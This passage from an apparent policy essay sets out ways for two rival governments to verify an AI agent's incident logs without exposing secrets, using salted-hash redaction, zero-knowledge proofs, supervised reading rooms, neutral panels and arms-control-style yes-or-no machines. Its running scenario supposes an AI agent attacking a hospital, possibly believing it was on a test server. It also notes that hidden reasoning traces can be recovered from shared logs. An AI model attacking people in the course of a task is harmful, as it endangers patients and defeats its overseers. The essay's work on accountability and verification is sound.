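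For reasoning text, the software could salt each sentence separately, so that A could reveal only the sentences about the choice of target. But A could then quote selectively. "Looks like a copy of it" would sound innocent even if the agent realised its mistake in the next sentence, which A kept hidden. B should therefore be able to ask for the sentences on either side of any that A reveals.

Developers can also protect reasoning text from copiers by rewriting it. Ma and colleagues had an AI model reword the reasoning while keeping the answers correct, which cut the accuracy of models trained on the reworded text by up to 61.3%. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disputes that such defences hold up. Either way, rewriting would spoil the evidence, because B would be reading words that the agent never wrote and that didn't match the deposited hash.

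Companies should also remove any encrypted reasoning from the files they export. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that outsiders could recover the hidden text from some shared session logs.

### Proving a statement about a hidden entry

With salted hashes, A must either reveal a field or keep it hidden. A zero-knowledge proof lets A convince B that a statement about a hidden field is true without revealing anything else about it. For example, the company could prove that the number of files in a hidden entry matches the hospital's count. It could also prove that no entry before 02:17 contains the hospital's network address, which would be evidence that nobody had entered it as a target in advance.

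Proving a statement about one log entry should take seconds on an ordinary computer. In July 2025 Google released software that lets a phone prove a single fact from a signed identity document, such as that the holder is over 18. Its designers had earlier reported that a proof took about 1.2 seconds, and a proof about a log entry with its 20 tree hashes involves a similar amount of hashing.

Proving that something is absent takes more computation, because the calculation has to cover every entry. Reef, a system cryptographers published in 2023, can prove whether a hidden document matches a text pattern. It has handled 32 million characters, more than the roughly 20 million in an agent's log of 5 million tokens. The receiver can check the proof in under a second, though producing it takes much longer.

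Proofs about the model's own calculations are still too slow for a crisis. zkGPT, a 2025 system, took just under 25 seconds to prove one run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The agents in recent incidents ran on far larger models and produced millions of tokens.

Choosing which statement to prove may be the hardest part. A proof that the log never mentions the hospital's address would be of little use if the operator had given the agent the hospital's name. Engineers from both countries would need months to agree on useful statements, write the programs and check them for mistakes, so they would have to do this before an incident.

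### A supervised reading room

Some questions need human judgement, such as whether the agent seemed to believe it was on a test server. A could let a few of B's experts read the log in a room that A controls, perhaps in its embassy in B's capital. The experts would leave their phones outside, use an offline computer, and write their answers to agreed questions on a form. Officials from both sides would read the form before anyone took it out of the room. The outside investigators at OpenAI worked under similar but looser terms.

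A reading room protects very well against distillation, because nobody can memorise enough text to train a model. It is much worse at keeping a software flaw secret, because an expert can easily remember one command. The company should therefore hide such commands even in the copy the experts read.

B's experts could instead write a program that searches the log inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, and returns only the agreed answers. Since anyone with physical access can defeat the protections of current chips, the computer should be kept where neither side can be alone with it. The two sides also need to limit the number of questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one item out of 1,048,576, so B could recover a short password through a series of questions that each looked harmless. A should be able to refuse a question, and the form should record the refusal.

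### Who could be the neutral party?

A neutral party could keep a sealed copy of the evidence, examine it, or both. Aviation has a partial precedent. After Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, it took the damaged flight recorders to France, whose accident investigation agency extracted the data that July. Iran did not have to hand the recorders to the United States, whose companies had built the aircraft. But the arrangement took six months, and Iran kept control over what to publish.

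No existing organisation is an obvious choice for AI logs:

| Candidate | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute of a third country, such as Singapore | Technical staff, and working relations with both sides | Either power could put pressure on its government |
| A United Nations body | Both countries are members | No established laboratory for examining model logs |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Experience of testing models | China was not among its initial members |
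| The world AI organisation that China has proposed | Beijing would be likely to accept it | Washington would be likely to reject it |
| A private evaluator such as METR | Has already read the logs of a real attack | American, and dependent on developers for access |

A panel might be easier to agree on than an organisation. Each government could name one expert, and those two could choose a third from another country. If the panel only has to store the evidence, the company can encrypt the file and split the key into three parts, one each for A, B and the neutral party. If any two parts are enough to open the file, B and the neutral party could open it without A's consent. A would probably insist on requiring all three, which would give it a veto.

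### A machine that answers yes or no

Arms inspectors have faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. They want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the host cannot reveal its design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that takes sensitive measurements but displays only an agreed result. At Los Alamos in August 2000, American scientists showed Russian officials one that measured a real weapon component and displayed the result with coloured lights.

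Both sides have to trust such a device. The host worries that it secretly records the measurements, and the inspector worries that somebody has rigged it to show a green light. A team from Princeton and Yale published a trial in 2016 that avoided electronic measurement of the secret. They sent neutrons through an object towards detectors in which the neutrons produce countable bubbles. The host loads each detector with bubbles in advance, so that a genuine object brings them all to the same total. With invented numbers:

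```
                         detector 1   detector 2   detector 3
loaded by the host              400          800          100
added by a real warhead         600          200          900
total                         1,000        1,000        1,000

added by a fake                 600          500          900
total                         1,000        1,300        1,000
```

The inspector sees only the totals. If they are equal, the object matches, but the inspector learns nothing about its shape or materials. To stop the host from loading the detectors to suit a fake, the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the object and which to use on a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The team tested the method on arrangements of steel and aluminium blocks. Matching arrangements gave a uniform image, and differences between arrangements were visible in the image. The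 trial supports the principle, but testing metal blocks in a laboratory is very different from inspecting warheads at a military base.

For AI logs, the two governments could together write a short program to read the log and buy ten identical, simple computers in a third country. B would pick one computer at random to run the program and take the other nine home to check for tampering. A would destroy the computer that read the log, so that no data could leave with it. Before the real test, B could try the program on invented logs, some containing an order to attack the hospital.

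Checking the log with a program would work for exact questions, such as whether a certain address or account appears before a certain time. Both sides would find it much harder to trust a program that had to judge intent. A program's answer would also be no more reliable than the log itself.

### Which methods are fast enough?

No two governments are known to have tried any of these methods on AI logs, so the times here are estimates.

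| When | Method | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | Redaction with salted hashes | Logging software that adds the salts, and an early deposit of the root |
| First day | Zero-knowledge proof about one entry | Months of work on agreed statements and software |
| First week | Supervised reading room | A room, agreed rules and named experts |
| Following weeks | Neutral examiner | An agreement on who it is and what it may publish |
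| Investigation stage | Yes-or-no machine | Probably a year or more of joint design |

Developers should start with salted redaction because it is cheap, requires no agreement with a rival, and makes the other methods more useful. For instance, experts who read a log in an embassy need to know that it is the log whose root the company deposited before the attack.

Zero-knowledge proofs are probably worth preparing only for a few questions that will come up repeatedly. For most incidents, a reading room would let governments answer more questions for less money. A yes-or-no machine would make sense mainly for secrets that A could not show even to one foreign expert.

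### When the log reveals an unfixed flaw

Suppose the agent had entered the hospital through an unknown flaw in its records software instead of through a default password, and that hospitals in both countries use the same software. The log would then contain working instructions for attacking all of them. This problem is realistic, since according to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws.

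Either government might want to keep such a flaw for its own use. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether its agencies should tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours, so a warning to a Chinese manufacturer may reach the state before the flaw is fixed.

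A may not be able to keep the flaw secret from B anyway, because the hospital's own records could show how the agent got in. B's technicians might understand the flaw before A's do, and could use it against hospitals in A. Both sides would therefore benefit from fixing the flaw quickly.

In the first hours, the company should alert the software's manufacturer, and A should tell B which program to disconnect or which traffic to block. Neither step requires sending the command. In the log it sends to B, A would replace the command with a salted hash. Once the manufacturer has released a fix and hospitals have had time to install it, A can reveal the command and the salt, and B can check that they match the hash. A and B should agree in advance on a deadline for revealing the command, because the manufacturer may be slow. Google's security researchers normally give manufacturers 90 days before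 publishing a flaw.

B can't wait 90 days to decide whether it is under attack. Usually it won't have to, since the operator's instructions and the agent's choice of target are better evidence of intent than the command. But B might need to see the command sooner if it suspected that the command came from A's military. After B had disconnected the affected hospitals, one or two of its experts could go to the reading room and compare the command with known military tools. A would be taking a real risk by showing it to them, and might reasonably refuse if its own hospitals were still exposed.

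The agent may also have found flaws that it never used against B. B does not need them to understand the incident, so A can leave them out and list the omissions. But any hospitals in B that run the affected software still need the fix, so the company should report those flaws to the manufacturers too.
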